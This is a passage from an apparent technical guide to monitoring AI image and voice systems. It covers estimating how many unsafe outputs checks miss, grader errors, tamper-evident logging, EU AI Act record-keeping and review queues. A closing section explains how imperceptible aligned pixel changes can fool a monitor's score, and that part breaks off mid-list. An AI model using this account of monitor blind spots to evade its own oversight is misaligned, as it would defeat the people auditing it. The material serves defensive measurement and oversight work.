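Miss rates can be compared fairly only between models in the same test, not across the two system cards. In April OpenAI reported misses mainly as a share of violating images (3.9%), and in September as a share of all prompts (1.64% for the same model). As a share of all prompts, April's result is 27/3,112, or 0.87%, which is about half the September figure. At least one of the prompts, the grader and the checks must therefore have changed between the two tests.

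The 1.09% rate comes from prompts that OpenAI wrote to cause violations, whereas ordinary users mostly ask for birthday cards and product shots. Multiplying it by 4 billion images therefore can't show how many unsafe pictures reach users each week. If one request in 10,000 were as bad as the test prompts, about 4,400 unsafe images would get through each week; if one in 100 were, the number would be about 440,000. The test doesn't measure how common such requests are, so the operator has to examine live traffic. The same will be true of Images 2.6, which OpenAI has since released. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it.

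### Sampling the traffic that passed

The direct way to estimate misses is to draw a random sample of requests that no check flagged and have someone judge them. When unsafe requests are rare, the sample will often contain none. The rule of three turns that result into an upper limit. If a share p of the passed traffic is unsafe, the chance that n random samples are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an operator who finds nothing in n samples can be 95% confident that the true share is below

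3 / n

In the example with two checks in sequence, the monitor caught 903 unsafe requests and passed nearly 10 million others. The table shows what the operator could conclude from samples that contained no unsafe requests.

| Harmless samples | Upper limit on the unsafe share | Upper limit on misses per day | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 8% |
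| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 90% |

A monitor could still be missing 92% of harmful requests even if a team checks 3,000 passed requests and finds nothing wrong. The rule of three also applies to test results. For extremism, the Images 2.5 card reports no unsafe images from either new version, compared with 2.56% for Images 2.0. These percentages fit a test of 39 prompts, in which one unsafe image is 2.56%. With no failures in 39 prompts, the true rate for prompts of that kind could still be as high as 3/39, or nearly 8%.

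Estimating how many unsafe requests the checks miss is manageable if the operator samples more heavily where misses are likely. In the example, the first check flagged about 98,000 requests that the second check then cleared, and 47 or 48 of these are unsafe. Neither check flagged the other 9.9 million passed requests, which contain 50 unsafe ones. A purely random sample of 20,000 passed requests would include 0.2 unsafe ones on average. If the operator instead draws 10,000 from each group, the average rises to 4.9, almost all from the cleared group.

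The operator then has to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Each sampled request from the cleared group represents about 10 requests, and each one from the rest represents about 990. Finding five unsafe requests in the cleared group would give an estimate of 49 misses there. Finding one in the other group would add 990 to the estimate, and finding none would leave an upper limit of about 2,970 misses in that group. Risk-weighted sampling measures misses that triggered some response from the monitor much better than those that triggered none.

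Pinterest has used a more refined version every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of all views that goes to content breaking a given policy. A picture seen by a million people counts a million times as much as one seen by a single person. An item's chance of being sampled is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant gives even items with very low scores a chance of selection. Pinterest then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling.

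Samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone, at the same labelling budget. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the average level of violations of a policy. The estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting only reports would give a company a different picture of its problems. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual levels confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not how much prohibited content Pinterest's users see.

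Weighting the sample too heavily toward risky items can make the estimate less certain. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the uncertainty of the estimate by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest items, made the uncertainty 2.9 times as wide, because the few violations found elsewhere then carried very large weights. When the team made the risk score less accurate, the estimate stayed correct on average, but its uncertainty grew by up to 63%. Staying correct on average is valuable when auditing a monitor, since the operator may not notice that the score has deteriorated.

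### Estimating misses from the overlap

If two checks examine the same traffic, the overlap between them gives another estimate of what both missed. Biologists count fish in a lake this way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and find out what share of a second catch carries the mark. For two checks,

estimated total = caught by A × caught by B / caught by both

OpenAI's results for Images 2.0 allow a rare test of the method because they include a grader's total to compare with the estimate. In standard mode, the image layer caught 598 violating images, the prompt layer caught 529, and 658 were caught by at least one layer. The two layers therefore overlapped on 598 + 529 − 658 = 469 images, which means the image layer caught 88.7% of the prompt layer's 529. If it also caught 88.7% of all violating images, the total is 598 × 529/469, or about 675, which leaves an estimated 17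 misses. The grader found 685 violating images and 27 misses.

The estimate is too low because the layers' mistakes are correlated. The image layer catches a larger share of the images that the prompt layer caught than of the rest, so its recall on those images overstates its overall recall. In thinking mode, where the layers were almost independent, the overlap method estimates a total of 357 × 222/173, or about 458, compared with the grader's 464. It predicts 52 misses, but there were 58.

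A blind spot that both checks share doesn't affect the estimate. Suppose the test had contained another 100 violating images in a style that neither check recognises. The three numbers in the formula and the estimated total of 675 would stay the same, but the true number of misses would be 127. An operator should therefore treat the overlap estimate as a likely minimum and use random sampling to look for shared blind spots.

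To use the method on live traffic, the operator has to run both checks on the same requests, even when one result is already enough to block a request. This is easy for two checks on the prompt, but when a prompt check blocks a request, there is no picture for an image check to examine. The operator must also remove false alarms before counting. In the example with 1,000 unsafe requests, the two checks would flag about 101,000 and 201,000 requests, with an overlap of about 2,900. Putting those raw numbers into the formula gives an estimate of about 7 million unsafe requests.

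### Errors in the grader's own labels

All these estimates assume that someone knows which cases are truly unsafe. At this scale the "someone" is usually another model, and its mistakes can be larger than the quantity the operator wants to measure. Let θ be the true share of unsafe cases, r the grader's recall and f its false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues give the share that the grader will report as

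reported share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of cases are unsafe and the grader has 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It will label 0.09% + 0.10% = 0.19% of cases unsafe, nearly twice the true share, and about half of those will be harmless. Pinterest therefore focuses on reducing its grader's false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

If the operator knows r and f, it can reverse the formula:

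θ = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

This gives (0.19% − 0.10%)/(90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But the operator has to estimate f from cases that people have labelled. Suppose people confirm that 10,000 cases are harmless and the grader wrongly flags 10 of them. The true value of f could then be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected share anywhere from about 0.16% down to 0.01%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty from the sample itself. The uncertainty from labelled unsafe examples shrinks with the square of θ, so when unsafe cases are rare, an operator should use most of its human labelling on harmless ones to estimate f more precisely.

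The correction can mislead when the operator compares two models. The difference r − f, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a grader marking biology answers had a J of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using a single correction for both models could make the better one appear worse, with high statistical confidence. The grader marked exam answers rather than images, but a grader could also be less accurate on a new image generator's output than on the old one's. To rule this out in its comparison of Images 2.5 with Images 2.0, OpenAI would need human labels for each model. It acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

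The 27 misses reported for Images 2.0 could be too high or too low for the same reason. OpenAI has not published the grader's error rates, but suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly marked 1% of the harmless images as violating and overlooked 5% of the violating ones. The 685 images would then include about 24 harmless ones. If the checks rightly let these pass, they would account for most of the 27 reported misses. The 685 would also leave out about 35 violating images, and any of those that the checks overlooked too would be missing from the 27.

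Taking the consensus of ten judgements reduces only random errors. If each judgement were independently wrong 10% of the time, six or more of the ten would be wrong for about one image in 7,000. But if the grader misinterprets a policy or can't read a symbol in the picture, all ten judgements will be wrong. A grader that resembles the monitor it evaluates may also make the same mistakes and so mark them as correct. Pinterest reduces this risk by using a grader separate from the models that enforce its rules, and by comparing the grader's labels with the majority verdict of three people.

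For rare harms, an operator can avoid much of the problem by having people check only the cases that the grader labels unsafe. In a random sample of 300,000 passed requests from the example, about three are unsafe. A grader with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 300 requests, nearly all of them harmless, and a reviewer could check those in a day or two. This removes the false positives but doesn't count the unsafe requests that the grader missed, so the operator still has to test the grader's recall on known examples.

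## Keeping records and following up alarms

A reviewer can examine flagged requests only if the operator still has the photos and recordings from them. Operators often delete these early because they take up a lot of space and can identify people. Operators also need to store enough about each check to explain later why it did or didn't raise an alarm.

### What an investigator must be able to reconstruct

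Under the *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), logs should at least allow a provider or an authority to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Investigating a monitor also requires records of what the model received, what the monitor received, what each check found and what reached the user.

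Suppose the assistant begins its answer to the question about the two bottles with "Yes, you can mix them", and a guard model raises the alarm while the assistant is still speaking. The record might look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Question ends 14:03:22.0, reply starts 14:03:22.8, alarm 14:03:24.0 | How much the user heard |
| Versions | Assistant 7.2, guard model 3.1, policy 12 | Whether an update caused the error |
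| Preprocessing | Photo reduced from 4,000 × 3,000 to 2,000 × 1,500 pixels for both model and monitor | Whether both received the same input |
| File fingerprints | Original photo, reduced photo, incoming sound, reply | Whether a file produced later is the same one |
| Scores and thresholds | Dangerous combination 0.72 (threshold 0.60), hidden instructions 0.03 (threshold 0.50) | How close each check came to a different result |
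| Unfinished checks | Label reader stopped after 1,000 milliseconds | Whether "no alarm" means "harmless" or "not checked" |
| Decision | Reply cut off, spoken warning played | What the system did |
| Human verdict, added the next day | Unsafe reply, alarm correct but late | Whether the monitor worked |

The reply had played for 1.2 seconds when the alarm went off, so at 2.5 words a second the user had already heard "Yes, you can". This alarm would be counted as a success in a table of hits and misses, and only the recorded times show that it came too late.

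People can easily forget to record an unfinished check because nothing has happened. CEN's draft addresses this by counting an expected change that does not occur as an event.

Operators should store scores for all traffic, not just for alarms. If they keep only the alarms, they can calculate which requests a higher threshold would have flagged, but not a lower one. Ten scores for each of 10 million daily requests take up only 400 megabytes a day at four bytes per score. Operators should also keep old versions of the monitor, because a record that names "guard model 3.1" is of little use if nobody can run that version. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

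The parts of such a record usually come from different machines. Attaching the same number to every entry for a request helps with the scattered logs that Rao and colleagues heard about in their workshops.

### How much of the sound and pictures to keep

The size of uncompressed sound follows from the sampling rate:

bytes = seconds × measurements per second × bytes per measurement

A million minutes of speech a day is 60 million seconds. At 24,000 measurements a second and 2 bytes (16 bits) per measurement, it takes up 2.88 terabytes. Compressed to 24 kilobits (3,000 bytes) a second, it takes up 180 gigabytes. The table compares the options for that amount of speech.

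| What the operator keeps | Size per day | What someone can re-examine | Remaining privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed sound | 2.88 TB | Everything, including the exact input to each check | Voices, words and people in the background |
| Compressed sound | 180 GB | Nearly everything a person can hear | Almost the same |
| Embeddings, one per 10 seconds | 24 GB | Drift and similarity to other recordings | May identify the speaker or reveal content |
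| Transcript | 0.9 GB | The words only | Names, addresses and health details |
| File fingerprints, one per minute | 32 MB | Whether another file is identical | Can confirm that someone sent a particular file |

(The embeddings have 1,000 numbers of four bytes each, and each fingerprint has 32 bytes.)

Compressing a recording can change the score a monitor gives it, and may erase an alteration that an attacker hid in the sound. Photos involve the same trade-off. A small copy of the photo of the two bottles would show a reviewer the bottles, but not what the labels said.

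Embeddings can reveal the material they were made from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings. That result doesn't carry over directly to pictures or sound, but it is a good reason to protect embeddings as carefully as the original material. Embeddings also become much less useful when the operator changes the encoder, because old and new ones are not comparable.

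As a compromise, the operator can keep all compressed sound for 30 days, then keep only flagged recordings and a random sample until six months have passed. If the monitor flags 1% of recordings and the sample adds 0.1%, the operator stores about 5.7 terabytes at any time, compared with 33 terabytes for keeping everything for six months. The operator can later check the random sample for problems the monitor missed. But if a user complains in the seventh week after a reply that no check flagged, the recording will almost certainly be gone.

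### Faces, voices and illegal images

A photo of a face is personal data, and processing it can create biometric data, which is more sensitive. The EU AI Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, and CEN's draft repeats this definition. The check that protects users by comparing the assistant's voice with theirs could therefore create biometric data about them. The operator can reduce this risk by calculating the comparison in memory, storing the score and discarding the voice embedding.

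Photos and recordings can also include people who did not consent, such as a child talking in the next room. Blurring faces or altering voices helps protect them, but it can destroy the evidence. For example, a reviewer could not tell from a blurred picture whether Grok had digitally undressed a recognisable person. It is better to show reviewers a blurred copy first and require them to give a reason before opening the original.

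Operators need to store suspected child abuse material separately and give very few people access to it. US law requires online services to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and since 2024 it has required them to preserve the reported material for a year. An operator can't simply add such pictures to its test collection. The ordinary log can hold the fingerprints, scores and decisions without the pictures.

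### Who can read or change the log

Access should depend on the task. An engineer adjusting a threshold needs scores and verdicts but rarely photos. A reviewer needs the photo but shouldn't be able to delete the entry. The log should also record who opened each file. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes similar rules in another draft standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Under that draft, outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

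An operator under investigation may be tempted to alter its own records. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the previous entry's fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

H is an exact fingerprint, like those used to verify downloads. If someone changes the time of the bleach alarm from 14:03:24.0 to 14:03:22.9, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The operator could recalculate the whole chain, so it also has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. With hourly deposits, the operator could rewrite at most the last hour of entries unnoticed.

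The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a framework that combines hash chains with digital signatures and deposits with an outside party. A hash chain proves only that nobody changed an entry after the deposit, although the organization promises "mathematical proof" in place of trust in its press release. The entry may have been false from the start, and an event that the system never logged leaves no gap in the chain. Comparing the number of log entries with the number of requests on customers' bills is a simple test for missing entries.

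Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so an operator who may need to delete personal data can encrypt each photo or recording with its own key and put only the encrypted file's fingerprint in the chain. Destroying the key then makes the file unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

### How long three providers keep images and audio

The consumer terms that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published in 2025 had different limits for ordinary and selected material.

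| Product | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT voice | Sound and video clips stay as long as the chat is in the user's history, then up to 30 days after deletion | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons |
| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default, adjustable by the user | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed, even if the user deletes them |
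| Anthropic's Claude | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the conversation | Up to two years for flagged content, up to seven for the classifiers' scores |

Only OpenAI's entry is specific to sound and video. Anthropic's longer limit for scores is consistent with the comparison of media above, since a score reveals less about a person than a photo does.

Companies that rented models to developers kept records for shorter periods. OpenAI normally kept developers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and Google kept them for 55 days. Some of OpenAI's customers could arrange for it to store nothing except pictures that its classifier flagged as possible child abuse material, which it kept so that a person could review them. Providers can change such terms at any time, and courts can override them. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible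 evidence in a copyright case. A developer that needs records for six months therefore has to keep its own.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires logs only for high-risk systems. Some are systems for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

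Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines from the European Commission, under which the provider's intended purpose decides whether a system is high-risk. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about bleach. Software that ranks emergency calls by urgency or watches students through a webcam during exams is high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision.

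The Act gives most duties to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and some to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend use and notify others if it may present a risk, and keep the logs under its control | At least six months for logs |
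| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data according to a written plan | Over the system's lifetime |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 15 days at most, with shorter limits for some cases |

Article 12 of the Act requires logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and allow the deployer to monitor the system in operation. The Act doesn't list the data to record for most systems. The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* recommends starting from each identified risk, asking the developers whether existing logs would reveal it, and weighing the benefit of any new entry against its cost.

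According to VDE, systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage, have to log the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A face search system therefore has to keep the picture that led to a match, but does not have to keep pictures of passers-by who matched nobody.

Six months is the default minimum for keeping logs. *Record-Keeping* advises keeping them for the longer period if another law also applies, but Articles 19 and 26 allow EU or national law, particularly on data protection, to set a different period, which could be shorter. Six months may be too short for harm that appears slowly. For example, if software that scores video interviews treats people with a certain accent unfairly, the pattern may take years to emerge. CEN's draft would require a provider whose system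 could cause irreversible harm to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. The monitoring and incident duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, but in practice they should start on the same dates, because they concern high-risk systems and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed.

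Even then, a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can go on selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An emergency-call system that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore operate for years without the logs required of a competitor's system that went on sale a month later.

The Omnibus also changed who receives the reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, or the system is part of a very large online platform, the company will normally report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. Exceptions include regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to keep any data it needs to assess compliance, which could include recordings that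 an operator would otherwise have deleted after 30 days. The Commission must also publish guidance and a template for the Article 72 monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

From 2 December 2026, the Act bans any AI system, high-risk or not, that generates intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material. The ban does not cover a general image generator if its provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards and corrects misuse that it observes or that others report. The European Union lists content filters and abuse detection among the possible measures, and expects the measures to "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider without records of its alarms, misses and corrections would struggle to demonstrate this, as X and xAI did before the Canadian commissioner.

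### Two logging standards, neither finished

ISO/IEC 24970 is a general standard for recording events in AI systems, written for use alongside a risk management system. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, groups the triggers for a log entry into three kinds: those from operation, such as software errors and outlier inputs; those from automated monitoring, such as attacks and drift; and those from human oversight, such as interventions. The draft also requires the logging component itself to be monitored for anomalies. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system.

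prEN 18229-1, the CEN draft that defines traceability, adapts this work to the AI Act. It ties the choice of events to the aims of Article 12, adds rules for identifying people at a distance and requires providers to keep reassessing what they log. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical matters. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes this division as deliberate, with the international standard supplying the technical foundation and the European one the link to the law.

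Smith reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, and the German standards body DIN also lists a final European draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. CEN plans to publish the European edition on 14 June 2027. prEN 18229-1 is less advanced. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first group of high-risk systems has to comply. The schedule may well slip, since the standards bodies missed deadlines for the AI Act's standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

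The delay matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The only such standard so far covers quality management under Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Until prEN 18229-1 is final and listed, a provider can use it as a guide but not as proof of compliance.

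### From alarm to human verdict

Triage means deciding which alarms people should see first. The order should depend on both the alarm's score and how soon harm could occur. If someone may be mixing bleach and ammonia, the system should send an automatic warning at once. Suspected fraud might wait minutes, and a borderline advertisement could wait until the next day. The operator should also group alarms with the same cause, so that one faulty update doesn't fill the queue with thousands of duplicates.

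Waiting times grow quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. In a simple model with random arrivals and one reviewer,

average time to a verdict = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

A reviewer who can handle 60 cases an hour and receives 48 reaches a verdict an average of five minutes after a case arrives. If 57 cases arrive each hour, the average rises to 20 minutes. An increase of less than a fifth in alarms quadruples the delay, so urgent cases need their own queue with spare capacity.

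In the earlier example of a service with 10 million requests a day, the first check alone raised 100,940 alarms. If each alarm takes one minute to review and each person reviews for six hours a day, that would require about 280 people. Two checks in sequence raised about 2,900 alarms, which about eight people could review. Sound can take longer to review because people can't skim a recording like text. Marking the second at which the alarm fired lets the reviewer start there.

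Reviewers make many mistakes at scale. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Barrett noted that Facebook's systems and users flagged about 3 million items a day, and that the company's chief executive had acknowledged that more than one in ten decisions were wrong. That implied roughly 300,000 mistakes a day. This is a rough estimate for one company, and it includes both items wrongly removed and items wrongly left up.

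False alarms can also make reviewers worse at spotting real cases. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The volunteers were not trained moderators, but a queue from the first check alone, with 0.9% real cases, resembles the one-in-100 condition. The second check raises that share to 31%, so it may improve reviewers' accuracy as well as save their time. Operators can also mix known unsafe cases into the queue, which makes unsafe cases less rare and lets operators measure how many each reviewer misses.

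Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the 903 real cases that both checks flagged and wrongly confirm 5% of the 2,000 false alarms. They would act on about 813 real cases and 100 false alarms a day. If the action is closing an account and reviewers' errors are independent, requiring two reviewers to agree would cut wrongful closures to about five a day and correct ones to 731. But the errors may not be independent, since two people looking at the same photo of a toddler without knowing about the doctor may well make the same mistake.

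The record should also show whether a person opened the file. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues explain that US police may need a warrant to open a reported file if the company hasn't indicated that an employee viewed it. An automated report that leaves this out can delay an investigation.

### Appeals, incident reports and repairs

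An appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the first verdict, since knowing it could influence their own. The reviewer needs the original evidence, so the operator has to keep it for as long as people can appeal. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, most online platforms can't leave decisions on complaints to software alone, and they must give users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. If a service deleted flagged photos after 30 days, its reviewers couldn't check them when a user complained in the fifth month.

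Successful appeals reveal false alarms but provide little information about misses, because people whose harmful requests got through don't appeal. Counting successful appeals also understates false alarms if many users give up. An unusually high success rate is still worth investigating, as it was for the Colombian cartoon on Meta's list.

Some alarms are caused by serious incidents. The AI Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Once Article 73 applies, the provider of a high-risk system will have to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if someone died and two days for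 disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a low priority to a caller with a heart attack, who then dies. If the emergency service learns of the mistake on 1 March, the provider must report it by 11 March, even if the service took a week to pass on the recording. The provider can submit an incomplete report and add to it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. It should therefore copy the model, monitor and settings before repairing anything.

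The repair depends on which part failed. In the two-bottle case, the guard model was right, so lowering its threshold would not help. The reply started 1.2 seconds before the check finished, so the operator could hold back replies to questions about mixing products until the check is complete. If the score had been 0.55, just under the threshold, the operator could use the stored scores to estimate how many extra alarms a threshold of 0.50 would have raised last month. If a list of prohibited files contains an error, the operator needs to correct the list and find everyone whose files matched the wrong entry.

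Before releasing the repaired monitor, the operator should test it on the failed case, variations of that case and a sample of ordinary traffic, because a change that catches one more bottle may also flag thousands of harmless kitchen photos. The operator should then run the new version on stored requests to find earlier cases of the same fault. Under the 30-day schedule described above, this search can cover all recordings from the past month, but only flagged recordings and the random sample from before then.

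## Why high-dimensional inputs limit monitoring

Running a repaired monitor on stored requests shows how it handles pictures people have already sent, but not how it would handle every picture they could send. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels holds 1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has about 7.6 million digits.

Most of these images would look like static, but even crude pictures are too numerous to test. An 8-by-8 grid of black and white squares allows 2⁶⁴ patterns. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, and at that rate, producing every pattern would take about 88 million years.

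An operator can estimate how often a monitor fails on ordinary traffic by testing a sample of pictures. The rule of three works the same way however many values each picture contains, but it applies only to traffic like the sample. Four arguments suggest that monitoring is much harder for new kinds of pictures and for deliberately altered ones.

### The most probable picture is not a typical one

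An input can be unfamiliar even if a model assigns it a high probability. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but nobody will ever see that sequence. Real sequences contain about 600 heads, because there are vastly more sequences of that kind.

The same thing happens with a standard Gaussian, which draws each value independently from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its probability density (probability per unit of volume) is highest at the centre, where every value is 0. But the squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of d squared values, which average 1 each, so

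typical distance = √d = √3,145,728 ≈ 1,774

The spread around this distance is about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 1,771 and 1,777. The density is higher at the centre than at this distance by a factor with about 683,000 digits, but the region near the centre has so little volume that practically no samples fall there.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that real image models also give high density to pictures unlike those they were trained on. They trained Glow, a model that computes a density for any picture, on one collection and tested it on another. The scores below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the picture. A lower score means a higher density.

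| Training pictures | Score on new pictures of the same kind | Score on unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. A monitor that flagged improbable pictures would flag the familiar animals before the house numbers. Two other types of image model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate the animals as more probable.

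Researchers have offered several explanations. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the averages and variances of the two collections and the shape of the model's density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect is most likely when the unfamiliar pictures are "simpler" than the training pictures. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed that the house numbers, like the centre of the Gaussian, have a high density but almost no chance of appearing in a sample. They acknowledge that another team had considered this explanation and judged it not crucial.

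Their remedy is to flag pictures that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. For a batch of M pictures, the monitor raises an alarm if

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − usual average| > ε

where p(x) is the density and ε the tolerance. With Glow trained on animals and vehicles, this test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches.

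The test fails when familiar and unfamiliar pictures have similar densities. When the team trained Glow on celebrity faces, the animals and vehicles had almost the same densities as the faces, and no threshold could separate them. Results also depend on the model. For models trained on clothing, the test flagged every batch of 25 pictures of letters when it used Glow or the VAE, but only 1% of batches when it used PixelCNN.

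These problems arise when the monitor relies on density, and the best response is to use something else, such as distances between embeddings. That avoids the image models' misleading densities, but the number of dimensions still affects which distances are normal. A threshold of 3 for Mahalanobis distance made sense for embeddings of two numbers. With 1,000 numbers and a bell-shaped distribution, familiar inputs lie about √1,000 ≈ 32 from the average, so the same threshold would flag all of them. An input at a distance of 20 would be highly abnormal despite being closer to the average than familiar inputs, so the monitor needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

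### Tiny changes that add up

Suppose a monitor computes a linear score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and in an ordinary image the smallest step between them is 1/255. Some of the d weights are 1/√d and the rest are −1/√d, so their squares add up to 1.

If every value changes by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the score, the total shift is

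d × (1/√d) × (1/255) = √d/255 ≈ 7

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the typical shift is only 1/255, or about 0.004. The gap between the two grows with image size.

| Image size | Values | Shift if all changes align | Typical shift if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 7.0 | 0.004 |
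| 4,000 × 3,000 | 36,000,000 | 23.5 | 0.004 |

A person would notice neither change. A monitor that measured only the picture's distance from the original couldn't distinguish the two, because that distance is √d/255 for both. Good performance on grainy photos shows that a monitor can handle random changes, but it is little evidence that the monitor can handle deliberate ones.

The weights determine whether a shift of 7 matters. If they are all positive, the score measures brightness and runs from 0 to 1,774. The aligned change then brightens the photo imperceptibly, and a shift of 7 is trivial. If the signs form a random pattern and pixel values typically vary by 0.25, the scores of ordinary photos also vary by about 0.25, so a shift of 7 is 28 times the usual variation. Small changes are therefore dangerous when the score responds to patterns that hardly vary in ordinary photos.

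The calculation also assumes that the score is linear and that the attacker knows the weights. Neural networks are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the input changes only slightly. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument to explain why small alterations can fool neural networks. Keeping a monitor's weights secret gives some protection, but many guard models are free to download, and images altered to fool one model sometimes fool another.

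### What a robust detector would imply

An operator who can't make a model classify altered pictures correctly can try to detect and reject them instead. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that the two tasks are closely linked. If a detector withstands changes up to a distance e, then a classifier exists that withstands changes up to e/2, though running that classifier may take an impractical amount of computing.

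Suppose a detector labels the original photo of the bleach correctly. For any version in which no value has moved by more than 8 steps of 1/255, it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Now someone alters the photo by at most 4 steps per value. The detector can be used to classify the altered photo.

1. Run the detector on the altered photo. If it gives a label, use that label.
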